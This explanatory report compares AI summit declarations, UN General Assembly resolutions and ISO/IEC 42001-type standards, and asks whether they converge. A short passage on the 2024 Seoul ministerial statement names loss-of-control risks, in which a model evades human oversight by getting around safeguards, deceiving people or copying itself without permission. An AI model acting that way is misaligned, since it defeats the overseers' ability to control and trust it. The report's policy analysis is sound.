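# International AI safety commitments and AI management-system standards: what each requires and whether they are converging

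## What kinds of instrument are these, and what would convergence mean?

International AI safety commitments are public pledges by governments and companies about how they will develop, test and oversee artificial intelligence. The current wave began in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Many of the commitments concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI management-system standards describe how an organisation should run its policies, roles, risk processes and audits for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the best known of these, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023.

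International AI safety commitments and AI management-system standards overlap in subject. A company that signs a safety pledge may also hire an auditor to certify its compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, and a government would want to know whether the certificate is evidence that the company kept its pledge. The answer depends partly on what kinds of text the pledge and the standard are.

### Four kinds of text

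A summit declaration is a political text with no legal force. Government delegations negotiate it, states endorse it, and it mostly concerns what those states intend to do. The UN's International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who help to codify international law, is studying such texts in general. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the Commission's draft definition: a written agreement among states, international organisations or both that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The Commission was not discussing AI, but a summit declaration fits the definition reasonably well. It fits least well where it only records shared beliefs, since the Commission is interested in documents that contain commitments.

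A state that ignores a summit declaration faces embarrassment and perhaps awkward questions at the next summit, but no court or penalty. The words "as such" leave room for some legal effects. According to Fife, members of the drafting committee pointed out that a non-binding agreement can help show how states interpret a treaty they have already joined, and can have binding effects inside a country under that country's law.

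A General Assembly resolution comes from a standing institution in which each of the 193 member states has one vote. The United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* notes that most resolutions pass by consensus, without a vote, after informal negotiation. Resolutions address member states and international organisations, and on nearly every subject they are only recommendations. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* entry lists the few decisions that bind states: the UN budget, elections to certain UN bodies, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. Resolutions on AI are therefore not binding, but the Assembly can create UN bodies and give them instructions, so a resolution may have practical effects even when no state changes its conduct.

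*The Elaboration of General Multilateral Conventions and of Non-contractual Instruments* (1987), from the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, concludes that calling a resolution a "declaration" makes no legal difference. It also concludes that consensus adds to a resolution's authority, that a resolution can prepare the ground for a treaty or serve as evidence of customary law, and that a resolution binds states that have agreed in a treaty to be bound by it. For a subject as new as AI, these are mostly future possibilities.

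Firms write their own public pledges for customers, regulators and the public, sometimes at a government's invitation and with its help on the wording. These pledges fall outside the Commission's category of non-binding international agreements because Fife excluded private entities from the topic. On its own, a pledge creates no duty that a regulator can enforce, and the firm can usually rewrite it. A firm that breaks its pledge is likely to damage its reputation. It can also face liability under ordinary law if a false public statement misleads customers or investors, and a pledge copied into a contract binds like any other contract term.

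National standards bodies develop ISO/IEC standards for any organisation that chooses to use them. Use is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. An organisation that has promised a customer to follow ISO/IEC 42001 may lose the contract if it doesn't, and a certified organisation may lose its certificate. Governments often write standards into procurement rules or cite them in regulations. *AI governance and standards* (2025), published by the International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, argues for more of this while acknowledging that a cited standard can explain how to meet a regulation but cannot extend it. Unlike summit declarations and company pledges, international standards also have a special status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which gives governments a reason to prefer them to their own national rules.

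### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The committee for AI is Subcommittee 42 of the two organisations' Joint Technical Committee 1, or JTC 1/SC 42. ISO dates its creation to 2017 and lists the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, with one vote each. Some are participating members, which take an active part in the work, and others only observe. Outside organisations such as the OECD, UNESCO, the European Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications) have liaison status, so they can comment and propose new projects but cannot vote. Companies cannot vote either, but their employees take part as experts.

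ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in the current edition of their joint Directives. A new standard normally goes through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** Participating members vote, usually over 12 weeks. Two thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee with 17 or more participating members at least five must also nominate experts to do the work.
2. **Working draft.** A working group writes the text. By ISO's account its members act as independent experts, not as national delegates.
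3. **Committee draft.** National bodies comment for eight to 16 weeks, and the group revises until the chair judges that there is consensus. The chair may skip this step if the experts already agree.
4. **Enquiry draft.** All national bodies vote over 12 weeks.
5. **Final draft.** They vote again over six weeks, with no further technical changes. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical change goes straight to publication.

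The ISO/IEC Directives define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. Later ballots require at least two thirds of participating members' votes to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If 30 participating members split 20 to 10, the draft meets the first requirement but fails the second, unless at least ten other national bodies vote for it. In practice, a standard needs broad support, and a small number of determined countries can send a draft back.

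According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a standard usually takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, and the report expresses doubt that this process can keep pace with AI. Under the Directives, a project is cancelled if it has not reached its final vote within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Equal votes also do not guarantee equal influence, because much of the substance is settled in working groups. The ITU report describes participation as skewed towards large technology companies, because civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and staff to attend.

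A published standard can still be revised, though more slowly than a company can rewrite a pledge. Every standard has a "stability date", which ends the period in which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, that period is at most five years. The committee then confirms, revises or withdraws the standard, and each confirmation can add up to 12 years. ISO/IEC 42001, whose first edition appeared in December 2023, is therefore due for review by the end of 2028, but the committee can start a revision sooner.

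### Management systems, guides and tests

ISO/IEC 42001, often called "the ISO standard for AI", is a management-system standard. It covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. It does not test the safety of AI models, though people often speak as if it did. Because it contains requirements, which ISO standards express with the word "shall", an outside auditor can check an organisation against it and issue a certificate.

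ISO/IEC 23894 is a guide to managing AI risk. It offers advice, worded with "should", on finding, analysing and treating risks. It sets no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it, but an organisation may use it to build the risk process that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

Product and test standards apply to the product itself. One example in the ITU report is ITU-T F.781.2, which specifies test protocols and pass-or-fail evidence thresholds for medical software that uses AI. Some supporting documents fall between these types. They include ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of an AI system, and ISO/IEC 42006, on the auditors of management systems.

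Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a management-system standard may not include test methods, specifications or performance levels for an organisation's products. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore could not require a model to score below a set figure on a test of dangerous abilities, even if every country on the committee wanted it to. Such a limit would need a separate standard. This matters for convergence because some of AI firms' most specific pledges concern limits of this kind.

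### Timeline

- **November 2023:** AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park
- **December 2023:** ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001
- **March 2024:** The General Assembly adopts its first stand-alone resolution on AI
- **May 2024:** AI Seoul Summit, where firms sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments
- **July 2024:** The General Assembly adopts a second AI resolution
- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force
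- **September 2024:** The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact
- **February 2025:** AI Action Summit, Paris
- **May 2025:** ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42005
- **July 2025:** ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006
- **July 2025:** The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice
- **August 2025:** The General Assembly sets up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI
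- **February 2026:** AI Impact Summit, New Delhi
- **June 2026:** The International Law Commission's drafting committee reports on non-binding agreements
- **July 2026:** The date the General Assembly had set for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva

### Four tests of convergence

Convergence means growing agreement between instruments. Two texts can agree in one respect and not in another, so each respect has to be judged separately. Four tests distinguish the respects that matter most. The examples only illustrate the tests and are not findings.

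| Test | Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Do both texts give a term the same meaning? | A pledge and a standard define "incident" in the same way. | One text counts a near miss as an "incident" and the other counts only actual harm. |
| Shared requirements | Do both texts demand the same action? | Both oblige a developer to test a model for a named danger before release. | One obliges the developer to stop at a fixed level of danger, while the other lets it choose the level. |
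| Cross-reference | Does one text name the other? | A company's safety policy cites ISO/IEC 42001 by number. | A resolution calls for "interoperable AI standards" and names none. |
| Shared verification | Does the same evidence satisfy both? | One audit report establishes both that a firm meets a standard and that it kept its pledge. | The auditor checks the firm's procedures, but only a separate test of the model can check the pledge. |

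The Global Digital Compact closely resembles the failing example for cross-reference. In the passage that the International Chamber of Commerce quotes, it calls on standards organisations to work together on interoperable AI standards. This shows political interest in standards generally, but it doesn't direct readers to a particular standard.

Shared verification is probably the hardest test of convergence to pass and the most useful, because a firm does not have to prove the same thing twice and an outsider can rely on one piece of evidence. Cross-reference is a much easier test, since a company can cite a standard in a footnote without changing anything it does. A citation is therefore weak evidence of convergence unless the requirements also match.

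Failing these tests is not always bad. The draft report *Decoding AI Governance*, as summarised in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), argues that a set of well-connected instruments can be coherent without converging. Some participants in the expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues record also worried that harmonised rules drift towards the lowest common denominator. The four tests measure only agreement, so they would all show a pass if every text settled on the same weak duty, even though nobody would be safer.

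### Same words, different duties

Two AI developers could satisfy the same management-system standard, using the same vocabulary, and still release very different models. Suppose the standard requires them to assess risks against criteria they set themselves. One decides never to release a model that gives real help in making a biological weapon. The other decides that such a model is acceptable if only approved customers can use it. Both could meet the standard by writing their criteria down, applying them, keeping records and reviewing them every year. A pledge with a fixed limit on dangerous abilities would allow only the first policy.

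Negotiation also produces this gap, because delegations that disagree about what states must do can often still agree on a word. The Institut de Droit International distinguished six meanings of "principle" in General Assembly resolutions, ranging from a norm of the highest order to a guiding idea or a purpose to be achieved. A state can join the consensus with the weakest of these meanings in mind, or limit its approval in a statement explaining its position, without any change to the text.

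Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought that the instruments diverged mostly in language and infrastructure, and that their underlying goals were much the same. They suggested mapping instruments to one another, for example a national framework to ISO/IEC 42001 and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, to show firms that complying with one largely satisfies the others. That may well be true for many clauses, but the suggestion came from an anonymised meeting, and a map that only matched headings would prove very little, since almost every instrument has a heading for "risk management". A useful map would compare duties: who must act, what they must do, who sets the limit, and who checks.

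## What have states promised at AI summits?

Governments have endorsed summit declarations, whatever their titles, at four AI summits, in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The EU explicitly treated the Paris and New Delhi texts as non-binding when it approved them, as the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) and the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) show.

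The verbs in these texts are the best guide to what states promised. In diplomatic drafting, states that "take note" of something usually acknowledge only that it exists. Those that "recognise" something accept that it is true or important, and those that "encourage" something want others to do it. Only verbs like "plan", "resolve" and "commit" concern what the state itself will do.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

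Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, plus some narrower systems with harmful capabilities, that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". If "today" literally means November 2023, the definition would now cover many unremarkable models. The negotiators probably meant the most advanced models at any given time.

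The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mentioned problems of control, in which an AI system does not do what people intend.

The strongest verb is "resolve", which occurs four times. The signatories resolved to:

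- work together, through existing international forums, to make AI safe and beneficial
- intensify their cooperation on frontier AI risks and extend it to more countries
- support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety
- keep up a global dialogue on AI

A government could do all of this by attending meetings and funding some research. None of the four items includes an amount, a deadline or a named body, and the only date in the declaration is 2024, when the signatories expected to meet again.

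The declaration addresses testing as well as stating concerns, but most of what it says about testing applies to companies. It says developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations, and encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. Governments set themselves an agenda of building "respective" risk-based policies, along with evaluation metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise. "Respective" means that each country keeps its own policy, and the signatories accepted that these may differ. The declaration does not mention technical standards or interoperability (arrangements that let one country's rules or test results work with another's). The closest it comes is noting that cooperation on common principles and codes of conduct could be relevant.

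### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced a leaders' declaration with an annex, and a separate ministerial statement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement a day later. China signed neither, nor did Brazil or Ireland, which had both endorsed the Bletchley text.

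In the Seoul Declaration, leaders recognised the importance of interoperability between countries' frameworks for governing AI, and supported putting the G7's code of conduct for AI developers into practice. The annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, covers the science of AI safety. In it, the leaders "intend" to coordinate their efforts to, among other things, promote the development and adoption of international standards. This is the only explicit promise on technical standards in any of the summit texts. They did not name a standard, although ISO/IEC 42001 had been available for five months. They also listed steps they "may" take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating evaluations together.

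The ministers went further on risk. They described two kinds of capability that could make a frontier model severely dangerous:

- **Weapons:** the model could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- **Loss of control:** the model could evade human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

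This is much closer to being testable than "catastrophic harm" is. An evaluator can design an experiment to see whether a model helps a novice with a step in making a pathogen, and can at least try to measure whether it deceives its operators.

The ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds, the levels at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without added safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. This is the only task with a deadline that states set themselves in the summit texts. But because the ministers wrote only of a "plan" and an "ambition", a government that produced nothing would not strictly have broken a promise.

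Other undertakings in the ministerial statement are softer. Ministers planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They recognised their "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations of frontier models developed on their territory, where those models could pose severe risks, but did not promise to require such evaluations. They used the phrase "we are committed" for supporting innovation, AI education and advancing AI technologies, but not in the part on safety.

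The deadline passed with no thresholds in the next state text, the Paris statement. It doesn't mention any proposals for them either, though governments may have worked on them elsewhere. Outside the state declarations, companies made their own threshold pledges in Seoul. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, still discussed dangerous-capability thresholds in the edition published before the New Delhi summit.

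### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its subject. The summit produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces with a list of signatories. The list has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so it names 57 countries. It also includes international organisations and non-governmental bodies, such as the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a total of 61 countries and regional blocs. The 57 countries, the European Commission and the African Union Commission make 59, and late signatures may account for the other two.

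The Paris priorities were access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. Most of the concrete items were things that somebody had already started:

- Nine countries launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, to support shared data, open models and training.
- Participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, together with the International Energy Agency.
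- They supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.
- They reaffirmed a commitment, which the Global Digital Compact already contained, to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

The UN commitment turned out to be the most consequential of these, since the General Assembly created both bodies that August.

The statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to "keep addressing" AI's risks to the integrity of information and to continue work on transparency. The statement does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or the testing of frontier models. Its guiding principles include "policy standards", a vague term, but it does not cover technical standards.

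The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement, for largely different reasons. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that Washington gave no official reason. Explanations of the US refusal usually rely on Vice President J.D. Vance's speech at the summit. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reported that he told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reported his warning that excessive regulation could cripple the industry. The speech doesn't fully explain the refusal, because the statement hardly regulates anything and focuses less on safety than any earlier summit text.

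In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the head of the US delegation in New Delhi, criticised "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and complained that the UN's dialogue on AI governance maintained an atmosphere of fear. The Paris statement covers gender equality and the environment, and its signatories promised to start that dialogue. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the US objected to those parts of the statement, but the guess is based on a speech given a year later.

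The British government explained why it did not sign the declaration. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a spokesman for the prime minister, who said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. He denied that Britain was following the United States. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a UK minister, repeated both criticisms in a letter answering a question from the House of Lords. She added that the government had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

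Britain's complaint was roughly that the Paris statement did too little about danger, while the American speeches objected to focusing on danger at all. Britain's reasons fit the text well, but they are harder to square with the UK's later endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration, which has no more on global governance than the Paris statement and very little on security. The government may have changed its mind about what these texts are for, or it may have found a vaguer text easier to sign.

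### New Delhi, February 2026

India organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, access, science, energy efficiency and trustworthy AI. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the full text and the official list of endorsers. Under each pillar the signatories take note of, or recognise, one or more initiatives:

| Pillar | Initiative |
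|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for reusing successful applications |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a platform for tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
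| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook |

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, and the text supports this. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "safety", "standards", "testing" or "interoperability", although the benchmarks in the Trusted AI Commons might one day help with testing. Its signatories "remain committed" to "advancing our shared aspirations", which is so vague that a government would struggle to violate it. Some AI companies made their own voluntary commitments at the summit.

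Negotiators settled the text of the declaration before the leaders arrived in New Delhi. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, matches the final text apart from a few grammatical errors and the blank list of endorsers.

The United States endorsed the New Delhi text, which was compatible with the position Kratsios set out at the summit. He said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, and contrasted the American approach with "imposing global standards". He was not objecting to standards as such, since he then announced an American initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents. The New Delhi text includes respect for national sovereignty and support for industry-led voluntary measures. It omits the UN dialogue, human rights and gender equality, all of which the Paris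 text covered. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That seems right, but one signature on a text that imposes no duties is weak evidence that Washington is open to anything more.

China's endorsement is less surprising, since it had already endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts. The New Delhi text also put no constraint on Chinese companies or China's domestic policy. The declaration was easy for Beijing to sign for the same reasons it was easy for Washington, and neither government had to concede anything to the other.

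### How many endorsed the New Delhi text?

Reports of the total range from 86 to 91, mostly because states kept joining and because some writers counted only countries.

The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact has 91 endorsers, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), which quotes the Indian technology ministry. The ministry had counted 88 on 21 February, which Daily Sabah reported as 86 countries and two international organisations, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined. The official list on the embassy's page has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances rural projects. It includes Bangladesh but not yet Costa Rica or Guatemala, and adding them gives 89 countries and two organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for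 growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) also counts 89 countries and the EU, but leaves out the UN agency.

Here are the texts side by side, with Seoul's two groups of signatories kept apart:

| Text | Endorsers | Severe risk named? | Any duty with a date? | Technical standards mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Yes, "catastrophic" harm | No, only a hope to meet again in 2024 | No |
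| Seoul Declaration and annex, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | No | Yes, but none by name |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes, chemical and biological weapons and loss of human oversight | Yes, an ambition to propose thresholds before the Paris summit | No, only interoperability and testing guidelines |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs by CSIS's count | No | No | No, only "policy standards" |
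| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and one UN agency | No | No | No |

### Did wider membership cost safety content?

According to TIME, the summits were originally a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. By that measure they have gone backwards. The number of endorsers has roughly tripled since Bletchley Park, but the summit declarations no longer describe severe risks. Hosts may have gained the extra signatures by giving up the safety content.

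*AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an account by the consultancy DGA Group, reports that India originally proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. DGA Group attributes some of the softening to external pressure. It is reasonable to think that negotiators removed the word "safety" to get somebody's signature, and this is the best direct evidence of it.

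It is not clear that new signatories are the reason the New Delhi declaration omits the word "risk". Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley text in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France and Germany had all endorsed Bletchley's language about biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, yet they later accepted the New Delhi wording. Nothing suggests that new signatories such as Fiji or Paraguay persuaded them to. The Bletchley group was also already fairly diverse, with China, India, Indonesia, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates among its members, and its text still mentioned catastrophe.

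Two other changes explain the decline at least as well. First, the later hosts had different aims. Britain had wanted a summit about danger. CSIS notes that France wanted to attract investment to its AI sector and announced more than €109 billion of it, and India wanted to spread the use of AI in poorer countries. Second, the United States, the leading AI power, changed government in January 2025, and the new administration regarded a focus on safety as a mistake. A smaller summit with the same hosts and American delegation would probably have produced a similar result.

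DGA Group points out that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address, is also absent from the final declaration. This is further evidence against the idea that states traded safety for inclusion, since the word would presumably have stayed in if they had. Negotiators seem instead to have removed whatever anyone disliked, which is what usually happens when a host wants everyone to sign.

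Some people welcomed the move away from the "AI safety" framing, including Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, whose *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* was otherwise critical of the Paris summit. According to Brookings, the move appeals to poorer countries because they fear that cost and regulation will shut them out of AI, or that the systems they get won't fit their needs. A country where few people can afford a good model, or where the models barely work in the local language, has a real grievance that tests for biological weapons don't address. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, thought it was good for the world that people should stop seeing AI only as a race between the United States and China. There is also a safety argument for wide membership, since a dangerous model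 can harm countries that had no part in building it.

These are good reasons to hold a summit about access, and it would be unfair to criticise the New Delhi declaration merely for focusing on it, but the declaration is weak on access too. The signatories recognised the importance of affordable AI and took note of a charter, but nobody promised computing power, money or a date. If inclusion and access are goals in their own right, the declaration should have included something that a poorer country could later ask for. Dawn reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public, and someone who cared mainly about access could make much the same complaint.

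The Seoul ministerial statement has separate parts on safety, innovation and inclusivity. It addresses chemical weapons and self-copying models, and its part on inclusivity covers education, training, joint research and the participation of developing countries. Twenty-five of the 27 countries that signed it also endorsed the New Delhi statement, so these 25 had already shown that they can accept safety and inclusivity in a single text.

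### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Brookings notes that it follows the UN's global forum on AI, scheduled for July 2026, so the hosts will have to find work for the summit that the UN is not already doing. The thresholds are an obvious candidate, because Switzerland was one of the 27 countries whose ministers planned in Seoul to have proposals ready by early 2025, and neither summit since then has produced a text that mentions the thresholds.

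## What do the UN General Assembly resolutions ask of states?

The UN General Assembly's main texts on AI mostly ask states to spread the benefits of the technology and to help poorer countries build, use and govern it. The Assembly has not proposed thresholds for frontier models either. None of these texts binds states, but the most recent one created two UN bodies.

| Text | Adopted | Who led it | Manner of adoption |
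|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | 21 March 2024 | United States | Without a vote |
| Resolution 78/311, on capacity-building | 1 July 2024 | China | Without a vote |
| Global Digital Compact, annexed to resolution 79/1 | 22 September 2024 | All member states, in a long negotiation | Without a vote, after a late Russian amendment failed |
| Resolution 79/325, on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | 26 August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain, as co-facilitators | Without a vote |

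All four texts cover only non-military AI. This restriction probably made agreement easier, since no government had to discuss its own weapons. But the same general-purpose model can write letters for a hospital and analyse targets for an army, and the texts don't explain how a state should treat a model with both uses.

### The American and Chinese resolutions

The UN General Assembly's Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), began as an American draft with 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates but not China, India or Russia. More than 120 other states eventually backed it, according to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

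The resolution defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by a list of qualities, such as reliable, explainable, ethical and privacy-preserving, but does not specify how to measure any of them. One government could promote "explainable" AI by requiring developers to document how their systems reach decisions, while another could ask them only to publish a paragraph on a website.

The Assembly's firmest request is that states "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. States must already obey the human rights treaties they have joined, and each state can decide for itself which risks are undue.

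The Assembly only "encourages" most of the other measures, and only where appropriate and in line with national priorities. They include:

- testing for risks, and reducing them, before deployment
- ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities and incidents
- risk management and impact assessments throughout a system's life
- watermarks or labels on AI-generated content, where technically feasible
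- human oversight of automated decisions

The resolution doesn't specify which systems need testing before deployment, for which dangers, or by whom, although such testing is among the most important things a government could ask of a frontier developer. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, the American representative spoke of AI's many existential challenges when introducing the draft. The text is much milder. It mentions accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", but not biological weapons or models that evade human oversight, both of which ministers described in Seoul two months later.

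China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), is narrower. It encourages states, especially developed ones, to offer training, technical assistance, joint research and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". Its most definite instruction is for the UN Secretary-General to report at the Assembly's eightieth session on the problems developing countries face in building AI capacity.

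The United States and China were still cooperating on the subject at this point. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that the Chinese text had over 140 sponsors and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its help. He also attacked a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI. The Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and the American resolution contains almost the same words, even though the phrase could be read as a complaint about American policy. Both governments could endorse it because it doesn't specify which restrictions count as discriminatory.

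### The Global Digital Compact

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* covers internet access, online safety and data as well as AI. States found it harder to agree on than the two earlier texts. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that more than ten states broke the "silence procedure", under which a draft counts as agreed unless somebody objects by a deadline. Russia then submitted an amendment to the larger Pact for the Future at the opening of the summit due to adopt it.

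In the Compact's chapter on AI, states commit to supporting compatible approaches to governance, helping developing countries build capacity, and promoting transparency and human oversight. They will also set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Many of the Compact's other commitments, such as connecting every school and hospital to the internet, have a 2030 deadline, but those in the AI chapter do not. States will implement the whole Compact "taking into account different national realities".

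### Passages on standards

| Text | Wording | Who is to act |
|---|---|---|
| 78/265, preamble | "internationally interoperable safeguards, practices and standards" that prevent fragmented governance | States, through cooperation |
| 78/265, paragraph 2 | "the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" should help digital transformation | Nobody in particular |
| 78/265, paragraph 6(g) | "technical tools, standards or practices", for example to identify AI-generated content | States and others |
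| 78/265, paragraph 6(h) | "frameworks, practices and standards for training and testing" AI systems | States and others |
| 78/265, paragraph 8 | research on how to develop "safeguards, practices, standards and tools" | The international community |
| 78/311 | None | – |
| Compact, paragraph 58 | "interoperable artificial intelligence standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights" | Standards bodies |
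| Compact, online safety | "commit to standards as well as auditable public reports" | Technology companies |
| Compact, online safety | "common standards, guidelines and industry actions", and national child-safety standards | States, by 2030 |
| Compact, data | "data and metadata standards designed to prevent and address bias", and standards on reusing data | States, by 2030 |
| Compact, digital economy | "robust standards" to keep digital systems secure | Nobody in particular |
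| Compact, skills and public goods | "training standards" and "open standards" | States, by 2030 |
| 79/325 | None, only the "interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches | – |

The word "standard" means a level of quality in paragraph 2 of resolution 78/265 and probably a government rule in the Compact's passage on child safety. None of the passages names ISO/IEC 42001 or any other technical standard for AI.

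Paragraph 58 matters most because it is the only one addressed to the bodies that write technical standards. It is only a request, since the Assembly can't give orders to ISO or IEC, and ITU's own members decide what it works on. ISO, IEC and ITU have since begun joint work on AI standards.

The passage on technology companies comes closest to linking company pledges with standards, because it asks firms to commit to standards and publish auditable reports. But it is in the Compact's section on online safety, and was probably meant more for social media than for frontier models.

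The word "interoperable" appears in most of the AI passages, and it is a modest aim. In a United Nations transcript of a 2026 session on safe AI, a speaker from the World Intellectual Property Organization stressed that interoperability does not require one model of governance for everyone. For example, two countries could accept each other's test results and still disagree about which results should stop a release.

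### The scientific panel

Resolution 79/325, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for both new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works as follows:

- **Selection:** The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 experts, with attention to geography and gender. The Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible.
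- **Terms:** Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their governments.
- **Work:** They analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They do not test models.
- **Output:** They write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter thematic briefs if they wish, and present it at the Global Dialogue. They also meet the Assembly up to twice a year to hear its views.

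Governments do not have to approve the report, unlike the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers, which they approve line by line.

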